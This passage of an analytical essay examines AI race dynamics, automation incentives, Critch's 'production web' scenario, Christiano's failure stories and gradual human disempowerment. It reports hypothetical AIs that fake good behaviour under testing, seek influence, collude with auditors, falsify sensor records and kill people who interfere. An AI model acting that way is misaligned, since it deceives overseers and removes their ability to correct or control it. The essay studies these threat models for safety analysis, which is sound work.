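Several popular policies also fail in the model because they don't change a firm's incentive to automate the next task. A universal basic income gives people more to spend, but a firm still gains just as much by automating another task. A tax on profits takes the same fraction whatever the firm does. Retraining helps to the extent that workers find new income. The only complete remedy is a tax on each automated task equal to the damage done to other firms, which is $30 in the example with seven firms. This tax provides the enforcement that a prisoner's dilemma requires, and a government can demand the payroll records it would need to apply it.

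The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes one industry, one period and identical firms, and in its basic version wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the problem usually shrinks but doesn't disappear. More productive AI makes it worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others and none succeeds. But if laid-off workers move into better-paid jobs, as has often happened in the long run after earlier waves of technology, the result reverses and firms automate too little. Layoffs have not yet been large enough to test the model.

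The model is also about lost demand rather than lost control. Its firms have human owners who decide how much to automate, and the government can still tax them. The firms' dependence on human customers even gives people some protection. A firm that sold only to other automated firms would lose nothing when workers stopped spending, so it would avoid this trap, but it could also ignore humans more easily.

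The model does, however, support part of the second premise. If handing decisions to AI brings a firm large gains and spreads the harm across society, foreseeing the harm will not be enough to prevent it. The model also suggests that the pressure to automate is strongest in industries with many small firms. A monopolist would bear all the lost sales itself, so it would automate only as much as suited the industry as a whole.

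### Whether fear of catastrophe would be enough

Carl Shulman, who helped build the 2013 race model, argued in a 2021 exchange with Critch that the threat of extinction might change competitors' incentives, since lost sales are minor by comparison. He thinks a handful of governments could force a slowdown. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of roughly $130 trillion worldwide. Such governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than their own leaders' survival.

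Shulman compares the AI race to nuclear war rather than climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born. Many countries have to take part, and each is tempted to leave the work to others. A nuclear war would kill the leaders who started it, along with their families and voters, and the few governments able to start one have avoided it since 1945. If a runaway AI would kill everyone, those racing to build AI would die too. Leaders with good AI advisers would hear about the danger in time. They could also slow down a lot without losing their lead, because smaller rivals are so far behind.

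Shulman says this depends on the AI advisers being aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe. The great powers must also stay far enough ahead that small countries or companies cannot match them in AI or weapons of mass destruction. Even then, he accepts that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thinks they probably would not.

The race model already includes a disaster that harms everyone equally, and its teams still race when enmity is high. Shulman's argument therefore works best if the great powers would much prefer a rival's success to extinction, which seems reasonable. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and all capabilities public, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to about 10%, which is still a terrible risk.

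*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that nuclear war offers no prize, whereas the first country to build superintelligence might expect an enormous one. Such a prize can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who thinks racing carries a 10% risk of ruin will still race if victory looks twice as good as a shared slowdown, since a 90% chance of 2 is better than a certain 1. At a 60% risk, the same leader would hold back. So whether leaders race depends heavily on how dangerous they believe the technology is.

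Leaders agree much less about the danger of AI than they did about that of nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone could see after Hiroshima. A race can result even if only one side is skeptical. Suppose A fears a catastrophe and has the payoffs of the assurance game, while B dismisses the danger and has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B will race whatever A does. A knows this and races too, because being left behind would be worse. For both to slow down, B would have to change its beliefs or face a penalty for racing.

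An agreement to slow down would also be harder to check than a limit on missiles was during the Cold War. Satellite images could be used to count missile silos. They can also reveal large data centers, but they can't show how carefully the people inside test a new model. A limit on chips or electricity would be easier to verify than a promise to be careful, although it would become less useful as developers learned to do more with the same hardware.

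### What the companies have done

The companies' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it promises to remain more protective than the rival. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

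A conditional promise like this makes sense in an assurance game. A company that would rather be careful promises to be careful as long as the others are. But the least careful developer can then set the standard for everyone. If one company drops a safeguard, a second may do the same and cite the first as its reason, and a third can then cite both.

Antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree on a common standard, which would be the obvious answer. Competitors normally may not agree to hold back their products, because customers usually suffer when they do. According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work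 need not wait for one. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

The lawsuit may fail, but it threatens both binding agreements and public statements as remedies. A binding agreement between competitors is the natural solution to a prisoner's dilemma, and antitrust law is the main obstacle to it. In an assurance game, public statements might be enough, because each company only needs to know that the others are willing to slow down. If such statements can lead to a lawsuit, lawyers will advise executives to make fewer of them. A government could avoid this problem by setting the limits itself, as the automation tax would do for layoffs.

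The companies have cooperated on a narrower matter. Their AI models recently found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on December 5, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked them to pause this research, but the companies did not announce a pause in the statement.

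So two fierce competitors can jointly withhold something dangerous, at least when only they have it, the harm is easy to describe, and the government is watching. But withholding a finding requires little sacrifice, and neither company falls behind. Slowing the development of their models would require far more, and they have not agreed to do it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

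Governments can enforce limits on their own companies, but no higher authority can enforce limits on the United States and China. The two began to talk more seriously in 2026, agreeing at a May summit in Beijing to hold a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but the proposal left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

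Within a week the two governments had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". In November, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing advanced models before release. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

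These steps could help in an assurance game. A warning that an AI has escaped from a laboratory might keep the other side from mistaking the accident for an attack, and shared testing methods would let each side judge how careful the other is. But days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The phrase "always involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer weighs each decision or that an officer clicks a button to approve hundreds an hour.

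None of this obliges either country to slow down. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen he opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi may sincerely fear the technology, but China has much less computing power, and the side that is behind usually has less to lose from a slowdown.

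The United States has instead tried to slow China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the latest US restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the relationship. In the race model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity. If chip controls doubled the American lead, American developers could take twice as much care, but if the controls also doubled the enmity, the two effects would cancel out. A leader with more room for care may also choose to go faster instead.

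A real slowdown would require a limit that each side could verify on the other's territory, probably on large data centers or the chips inside them. The two governments have announced no such limit. The second premise is accurate so far, but it is less certain as a prediction. If the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will probably keep racing until somebody can penalize them for it. If they are in an assurance game, one frightening but survivable accident might be enough to persuade them to slow down, as long as both sides understood it in the same way.

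## How automated companies could escape human control while each serves its owner

The third premise of the argument is that competition will move decisions and resources from humans to machines. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes how this could happen in business through a network of automated companies he calls the production web. Critch thinks such a network could kill everyone even if each company's AI did more or less what its owners told it to. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this could happen only if the AIs were badly misaligned, and the two argued about it at length in 2021.

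### The production web, step by step

Critch's story begins with a new algorithm that can understand language and make plans. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly and settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives, and companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind.

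The most automated companies close deals faster than the rest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy of their own. New manufacturers join them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, electricity and a site. The network can now run without outside input. One member then develops an engineering assistant that can also improve the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

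For a long time the results look excellent, because the companies sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. But the companies start paying each other in digital currencies because human banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need to track what is happening. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. The companies are also hard to take to court, because antitrust cases mainly depend on showing harm to consumers, who are getting more goods for less money than ever before.

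People eventually agree that the companies are pursuing something other than human well-being, but by then no one can stop them, because their facilities are everywhere and well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep humans happy, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. They use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

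The early steps look like ordinary business, but the later ones are harder to believe. A company that sells to humans has a reason to keep them alive and able to pay, and Scott Alexander thought that a closed loop of companies selling only to each other could form only by accident. Governments would also have to let the network grow for years while they still had courts and armies. In one version of Critch's story, governments consider shutting the network down but find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

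Christiano agrees that a late attempt to turn back would fail. In a podcast interview (Filan and Christiano, 2021), he considers a collective system that has become much more powerful than humans. Humans would have no alternative to it, and it could stop them from reversing the changes. He says that almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he largely means machines, would oppose going back.

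### Why the order of events might not matter

Critch calls the production web a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a process that tends toward the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way and the rest follow, but anyone can be in front, which makes the process agent-agnostic.

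To keep one person away from the restaurant, it might be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to hold that person back. Critch thinks the same may be true of AI. Aligning or shutting down one system or company would not stop the process, and could even be harder than changing the rules for everybody.

He tells the story in four versions to illustrate this. Humans die out in all of them.

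| Version | Where automation starts | How banks and governments lose track |
|---|---|---|
| Managers first | Management software, which later leads to engineering software | Companies leave the banks for digital currencies |
| Engineers first | Coding software, which later leads to management software | Companies leave the banks for digital currencies |
| Banks adapt | Management software | Banks automate to keep up. Regulators demand better reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules, and strict countries give in or decline |
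| Fast version | Programs that make deals and hold money without human managers | Events move too quickly, and AI-run news sites spread favorable stories |

In the fast version, the programs have deals with almost every major company within five months. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day, and they give cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise demand regulation. In the second year they start to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, each producing five others a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week if none ran out of materials. Three of the programs come close to fighting over territory but agree to divide the planet among themselves, and humans lose even though the programs coordinate well with each other.

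Critch chose the same ending for all four stories, so their agreement is not evidence that the ending is likely. A better reason to expect it would be a force that pushes events back on course after a disturbance. Critch thinks competition is such a force and describes it as a *control loop*. A thermostat is a simple control loop. If somebody opens a window, the room cools and the heating comes on until the temperature recovers, whichever window it was. In the production web, a company with slow human managers loses business until it replaces them or closes. Slow banks either automate or lose their customers to automated banks.

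Suppose ten trucking companies compete, and one owner refuses to let software plan the routes. Her costs are 5% higher than everyone else's, so she loses contracts and eventually sells her trucks to a rival. The routes are still automated, but by a different company. She might have done better to campaign for a law that covered all ten companies. Legal limits on driving hours work this way. Trucking firms would save money if their drivers worked twenty hours at a stretch, but the limits apply to all of them, so a careful firm doesn't lose business by obeying.

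Competition is therefore a control loop that people can sometimes adjust. Critch accepts that it has raised safety standards in some industries, and that some robust processes are good. He endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for a market in which suppliers compete to provide regulation, so that regulation keeps up with the technology. He wants people to build AIs that strongly object to pushing humans aside. He also wants people to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says more work is needed to find that level for a given industry.

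### Christiano's version: AIs that make everything look fine

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a similar loss of control two years before the production web. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, and goals that are harder to measure, such as making people safer. Someone who wants to reduce reported crime can try many methods and keep whichever works best, and AI would make this kind of search much more powerful. But one method that works is to discourage people from reporting crimes. Similarly, an AI adviser might convince an investor that her fortune is changing the world when it is having no effect.

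For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the world grew more complicated, they would need AI to find those measures, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Some countries might try to slow down, but they would quickly fall behind in wealth and military power. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

Christiano also describes a more sudden danger, in which training produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Developers train an AI by keeping the versions that score well, and a version that sought influence would score well because doing good work is a reliable way to gain it. If developers then tested for good behavior, they might favor the systems best at appearing well behaved. Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be. They seem likely because many different goals give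 an AI a reason to seek influence. But training changes an AI gradually, so it might settle on the right goals before it was capable enough to fake them.

If many influence-seeking systems were running the economy, they would behave well for as long as people could replace them. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might cause a few systems to stop working as intended. The disruption would spread to others until people could no longer recover, and the remaining systems would then have no reason to keep behaving well. Christiano calls this a *correlated automation failure*. People could also lose control quietly, and military leaders might discover this when an order they issued had no effect. Carl Shulman complained that readers of such stories imagine a takeover without robot armies, even though any effective army would be robotic by then.

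Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is closer to the production web. "Outer" means the fault lies in what developers reward, not in how the AI learns from the reward. In the story, AI runs factories, investment funds and fleets of drones, and people can't follow what it is doing. Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives some reasons why: each system has seen far more data about its own field than any person has, the systems think very quickly, and there are a great many of them. So people judge the systems by results, such as whether products sell and whether cities survive in war games.

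In early failures, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy can tamper with the city's communications to make everything seem fine. After each failure, people add more cameras, penalties for fraud discovered later, and auditors to watch the auditors.

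These measures work for years. But the AIs learn from them to prevent any report of trouble rather than the trouble itself. Eventually the AIs take control of the sensors, falsify the records so that they permanently show good news, and stop or kill anyone who interferes. Long before that, people are frightened and could still shut the factories down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

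In this scenario, which was not Christiano's main forecast, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He thought a real collapse might well be messier and come earlier, with AIs openly committing fraud and theft while people argued about what to do.

The stories differ most in the machines' goals. When Critch asked which machines in Christiano's story were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were. Each one tries to make things look good, regardless of whether people are actually well. Critch says that each part of the production web is aligned well enough with the people it deals with that they let it keep running, but that the web as a whole is misaligned with humanity.

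### Whether a loyal chief executive would let it happen

Christiano doubted that companies that each served their owners could together produce such a bad outcome. He asked Critch to describe a decision by an aligned chief executive that would harm its own shareholders. He argued that an aligned AI, like a misaligned one, would automate its company, trade with other automated companies, and produce as efficiently as it could, so competition would not eliminate it. Unlike a misaligned AI, it would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished.

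An automated cement company might earn $1 billion a year and reinvest most of it. If drinking water ran short, a loyal AI could spend some of that money on desalination plants for the company's shareholders. The machines in the production web get all the electricity and steel they need, and Christiano asked why an AI that served humans wouldn't put the same effort into water and air. He also asked why it wouldn't warn the board. If the web were going to kill everyone, that would be a disaster by the AI's own standards, so it would seek the board's help in preventing it.

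Critch replied that the AI might well give a warning. In his scenario, the board and its AI chief executive at first hold regular "alignment check-ins", in which the board corrects the AI's understanding of what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board increasingly tells the AI to act without checking in. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other companies would stop skipping check-ins, but none can arrange this, partly because antitrust law discourages competitors from making such agreements.

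Suppose other companies' AIs make offers that expire within an hour, and the board meets once a week. An AI that waits for the board will lose those deals. The board can give the AI general instructions in advance, but those instructions won't cover every situation.

In Critch's account, the board makes the harmful decision and the AI loyally carries it out. Christiano disagreed. He called it a standard example of misalignment when an AI keeps the board content from day to day while moving further from what the board members really want. An aligned AI would keep serving the shareholders when nobody was checking, and would return their money when they asked for it.

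Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how difficult the check-ins are. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and boards that skipped the meetings were giving up an easy precaution to save time. If correcting the AI took a large fraction of the effort spent training it, it was badly misaligned from the start. This seems right. Critch's story is most plausible if the check-ins are easy but still too slow for the market, and Christiano may expect them to become much harder as AIs become more capable.

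Others asked why the AIs wouldn't solve the problem themselves. If thousands of loyal AI chief executives foresaw the same disaster, each could propose a pact to its board and then negotiate with the others. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that if aligned AIs were bad at cooperating, people could ask them to design AIs that were better at it. Critch answered that being loyal does not make an AI good at bargaining, and Christiano agreed. But the AIs in the production web succeed largely because they negotiate well, so it would be strange if they were bad at this one negotiation. If they made no pact, the more likely reason is that their boards or the law had forbidden it.

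Critch also suggested that the change might be so gradual that no single step would alarm governments enough to make them negotiate. In Critch's example, two countries both intend to preserve human values, but a business subculture that cares only about efficiency develops in one of them. Its companies do well, the country pulls ahead, and the other country copies them. Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future, and looking after humans would slow them down very little.

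Critch thought that the productive parts of rival countries might cooperate better than the countries did. Christiano could not see why, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free would lose out to one that charged for them. Critch gave the example of two monopolies that agree to charge each other less because both benefit, but companies loyal to their shareholders would make that deal too.

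### Whether small errors multiply

Critch also argued that alignment comes in degrees, and that it is unsafe to treat an almost perfectly aligned AI as a perfectly aligned one. He pointed out that 1 to the power of a million is 1, while 0.9999 to the power of a million is nowhere near 1. It is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

This calculation fits a chain of a million steps that must all go right. If each step has a 99.99% chance of success, there is practically no chance of completing the chain. Even with 10,000 steps, the chance is only 37%. But most of a company's decisions don't form such a chain. An AI that makes a million purchases and gets 99.99% of them right makes about 100 bad ones, and the other 999,900 are still good. The company's survival then depends on how bad the worst of the hundred are and whether anyone can undo them.

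If each AI designed its successor and passed on 99.99% of its own alignment, the errors would compound. 99% of the original alignment would remain after 100 generations and only 37% after 10,000. The loss would become serious only after thousands of generations in which nobody corrected earlier mistakes.

It also matters a lot whether the errors go in the same direction. Suppose each decision moves a company 0.0001 units away from what its owners want. A million moves in the same direction add up to 100 units. If each move is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel out, and the company typically ends up about 0.1 units from where it started. Competition gives some reason to expect errors in the same direction, because companies tend to keep the ones that save time or money. A steady drift that nobody corrects would therefore be enough to support Critch's worry, even without the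 full formula.

Correction can stop this drift, however. If a board restored its AI to full alignment after every thousand decisions, the AI's alignment would never fall below about 90%, even if the errors did multiply. The check-ins exist to make such corrections, so the risk of drift depends on whether boards would give them up. A nearly aligned AI might also become better aligned over time by helping people fix its remaining faults, as a conscientious new employee asks for feedback. Critch mentions this possibility but doubts that it would work for an AI that started very far from perfect alignment.

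Small faults can also do more damage when there are several AIs. One reader of the exchange imagined two systems whose goals are 90% human values and 10% control of resources, competing so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable. Suppose there are ten such AIs, and human well-being stands at 100. Each AI can seize resources worth 100 to itself, lowering human well-being by 10. Its own score gains 0.1 × 100 = 10 and loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it rises by one point whatever the others do. If all ten seize the resources, human well-being falls to zero, and each AI's score drops from 90 to 10.

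All ten AIs would prefer a pact, and the same reader doubted that very powerful systems would fail to reach one. An AI that tried to do what people would approve of might not compete like this. The example also depends heavily on its numbers. If each seizure cost humans 12 points instead of 10, an AI would lose 10.8 points and gain only 10, so all ten would hold back. Knowing that an AI is "90% aligned" therefore does little to help predict how it will behave.

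### Loyalty to shareholders and loyalty to the share price

Christiano's question assumed that companies aim to benefit their shareholders. Another commenter objected that they aim for a high share price, which can rise while the shareholders suffer. A company might poison the town where its shareholders live, exploit customers who also own its shares, or ruin a competitor that the same people own. If a fund holds 5% of two rivals, and one gains $1 billion by destroying $3 billion of the other's value, the fund gains $50 million on the first holding and loses $150 million on the second.

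This partly answers Christiano, because an AI could make all these harmful decisions while following its instructions perfectly. But the fault would then lie in the instructions, and an AI aligned with the shareholders' interests would point it out. Companies already cause harms of this kind, and pollution and competition laws limit them. The production web would end as Critch describes only if the shareholders left the same instructions in place while the air ran out.

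The outlook is worse for people who own no shares. Critch noted that many workers already feel used by their employers. Christiano agreed that the economy serves investors and skilled workers better than others, but distinguished this from the claim that companies fail their shareholders. Though separate, the issue matters for the wider argument because a company could serve its owners perfectly and leave everyone else with nothing, and its AI would have no reason to object unless the owners did.

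### A failure of alignment and of coordination

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed both 2021 stories for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought they were quite similar. Critch presents the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of alignment, but Shah thought the stories would no longer seem very likely if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe, and Critch agreed.

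If their AIs were well aligned, companies might still race, but they would spend their profits as their owners wished and warn the owners of trouble. If companies coordinated well, they could take the time to fix a misaligned AI before relying on it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that AIs are seriously misaligned and a 50% chance that their owners fail to slow down. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 20%, and halving either chance would halve that. They are probably not independent, because a race leaves less time for alignment work, so the chance of both would be higher than 20%.

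Christiano's main objection stands, because nobody in the exchange described a decision through which a fully aligned chief executive would help kill its own shareholders. Companies therefore need to be at least partly misaligned with their owners for the production web to end in everyone's extinction. Disempowerment requires much less. A board gives up its decisions when it tells a loyal AI to stop asking for approval, and if competitive pressure prevents it from ever taking them back, it has lost control even if the company keeps paying dividends.

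Critch is also right that competition affects how much misalignment owners will tolerate. He had earlier argued that reliability is a dominant factor in decisions to deploy a technology, but Christiano pointed out that people in the production web adopt less reliably aligned AIs because those AIs are more capable. Critch replied that companies will make an AI only reliable enough to protect their own market position, which may be far less reliable than a world economy would need to be to keep humans alive. Christiano, too, expects many customers to be satisfied with misaligned systems that please the board and pass the best audits people can devise.

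## What happens when economies and states stop needing people

A company that no longer needs human workers or customers can stop serving people, as the companies in Critch's production web eventually do. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. They think economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well because all three needed people to take part, and that AI will remove that need. They call the result gradual disempowerment. CBS News brought the idea to a general audience in October 2026 with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, in which one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

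People influence society partly through deliberate choices, such as voting or changing banks, and partly by being necessary. Suppose a city's bus drivers want safer shifts. They can vote for a new council, and the council knows they could also strike, even if nobody mentions it. Once the buses drive themselves, the drivers can still vote, but a strike would achieve nothing. Kulveit and colleagues think it is hard to see how much influence comes from being necessary, because every society so far has needed its people.

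Gradual disempowerment is mostly a case of displacement, so no AI has to seek power or disobey anyone. Much of the criticism is therefore a version of Christiano's question to Critch about why loyal AIs would let their owners come to harm.

### Wages, shares and votes

The economic part of the argument starts with wages. If a machine can do a job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than the machine would cost:

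highest wage = computing needed for an hour of the work × price of that computing

If an AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work with ten units of computing at 20 cents each, her wage of $30 an hour can't stay above $2 for long. If the AI becomes four times as efficient, the limit falls to 50 cents. But other users might bid up the price of computing, and someone whose job would take an AI a lot of scarce computing could still earn a good living.

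In 2025 the economist Pascual Restrepo modeled an economy in which machines can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labor's share of total income approaches zero. That share can shrink toward zero even if wages hold steady. If workers earn $10 trillion in a $20 trillion economy, and still earn $10 trillion when the economy has grown to $1,000 trillion, their share drops from 50% to 1%.

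In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do, but they collapse once machines can do everything. Wages can also fall earlier if automation displaces workers faster than companies build new equipment for them to use.

People who lose their wages still have their votes and any shares they own. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that wages will end but doubts that this will make humans as a whole poor or powerless. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, they could probably save very little, because cheap copying would push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax their earnings at more than 50%. Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to become extremely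 rich, rather than everyone to lose control.

| Person | Income once wages disappear | Remaining influence | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with no savings | Government payments | A vote | Elections still decide what the government does |
| Retiree with shares | Dividends | A vote, and a tiny say in some companies | Courts still protect property |
| Controlling owner of an AI company | Profits | Power to appoint and dismiss managers | The company's AI still follows orders |

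Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is less secure than it looks because it depends on the state to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a retiree who lives on dividends has no other income. Investors might also miss the companies that come to matter. Someone who invested in the largest firms of 1900, for example, would have owned many railroads but none of the companies founded later that overtook them.

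Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects many AIs to have no real owner before long, because an AI that gathers resources and pursues a goal freely will do better than one that has to wait for a human. Davidson can't see why competition would require this, since an owner could let her AI trade all year without checking on it and still own the money. He seems right about legal ownership, because competition gives people a much stronger reason to give up decisions than to give up property. But the owner benefits from her property only if the AI hands over the money when she asks for it.

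### What governments need citizens for

Rulers have a reason to keep the public reasonably content because they depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and because citizens might rebel. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits to have little incentive to give its citizens a say.

Mowshowitz agrees with most of their argument but doubts that taxes matter so much, and many citizens of democracies pay little or no income tax and still vote. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or stop working. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and productive, and they have needed people to carry out their orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, and the security forces gathered to stop them stood aside. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with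 armed drones would not have to rely on people who might refuse its orders.

The best available evidence comes from *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their income from oil or other natural resources. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a precedent for states that no longer depend on taxing their people's work. Saudi Arabia, for example, charges its citizens no income tax and provides them with free health care and many public jobs, but it holds no national elections. If AI made a government rich, its people might likewise live fairly comfortably with very little political power.

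Norway, the obvious counterexample, has had large oil revenues for half a century and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil. Political scientists also disagree about how much harm oil does. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. If they are right, many oil states would have become autocracies even without oil.

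The comparison with rentier states understates the danger in one respect. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but an oil state still needs soldiers, police, engineers and clerks, even if it hires some of them abroad. AI could replace all of them. Rentier states show that a government can look after people for a long time without giving them power. They give much less reason to think that an established democracy would stop holding meaningful elections because its revenue came from machines.

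### Culture that machines produce

Culture, including beliefs, customs and tastes, has until now depended on people to create it and pass it on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out. The Shakers, a Christian group whose members don't have children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. If AI systems wrote the books, ran the discussions and kept people company, an idea could spread widely even if it made its human followers poor, lonely or childless.

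Davidson considers this one of the argument's best points, but he expects people to limit the damage through their choices as consumers. As long as humans have most of the money, producers will compete to please them. People who spend their lives on harmful entertainment will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well.

The weakness in this reply is that culture also shapes what people want to buy, as advertisers have long known. Wealth does little to protect people from this influence. Anonymous social media accounts run from poor countries for small payments have influenced the political views of very rich Americans. An AI that talked to someone every day could have far more influence than such an account.

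More AI content doesn't necessarily mean more influence. Suppose that groups hostile to human interests pay for 99% of all AI writing, and friendly groups pay for 1%. If that 1% is enough to produce articles as witty and absorbing as anyone could want, readers can still choose the side they prefer. The outcome would then depend on who controls the recommendations people use to find things to read.

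### How one loss could lead to another

If people lost influence in only one of these areas, they could use the other two to win it back. Citizens could vote for a tax on AI profits, and newspapers could expose a government that ignored voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this will become harder because the losses reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which brings friendlier laws and more profit. Governments can use AI to influence what people believe, which makes it harder for people to organize against them.

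*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025) complains that critics keep moving the problem from one part of society to another. If the worry is that people will lose economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute income. If it is that the state may stop responding to citizens, they answer that democratic values will prevent this, and if it is that values may drift, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable on its own, but all the remedies depend on people who are losing influence everywhere for the same reason.

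If the economy, the state and culture each had a 20% chance of failing people, and those chances were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be less than 1%. If a single cause could make all three fail, that chance could be as high as 20%.

Such feedback doesn't always end with people losing all their influence, however. Suppose people have 100 points of influence and lose 10 in the economy. If each loss causes another half as large elsewhere, they lose 5 more, then 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If each loss causes another nine-tenths as large, the total approaches 100, which is all the influence they had. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Davidson also asks why the three wouldn't support each other in keeping people influential, since people start out with money, votes and a culture of their own.

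### Whether good advice would be enough

Critics of the argument often suggest that people such as shareholders and senators could ask an honest AI whether a planned reform would eventually leave them powerless, and vote against it if the answer was yes. The wish to keep their own power would be enough reason to do this, so they wouldn't need to care about humanity or make an agreement with anyone.

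Defenders respond by imagining a contest between two teams of humans and AIs, in which the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Team A will probably win, but its humans may no longer be in charge by then.

The result depends on how much B's condition sets it back. If B fell 1% further behind each week, it would have only about 59% of A's power after a year, but at 0.01% a week it would still have more than 99%. Critics expect the setback to be small, because B's humans don't need to approve every decision, only to be able to decide how to use what the AI earns for them. The setback could be large if obedient AIs were much less capable than disobedient ones, but then misalignment would be a large part of the problem.

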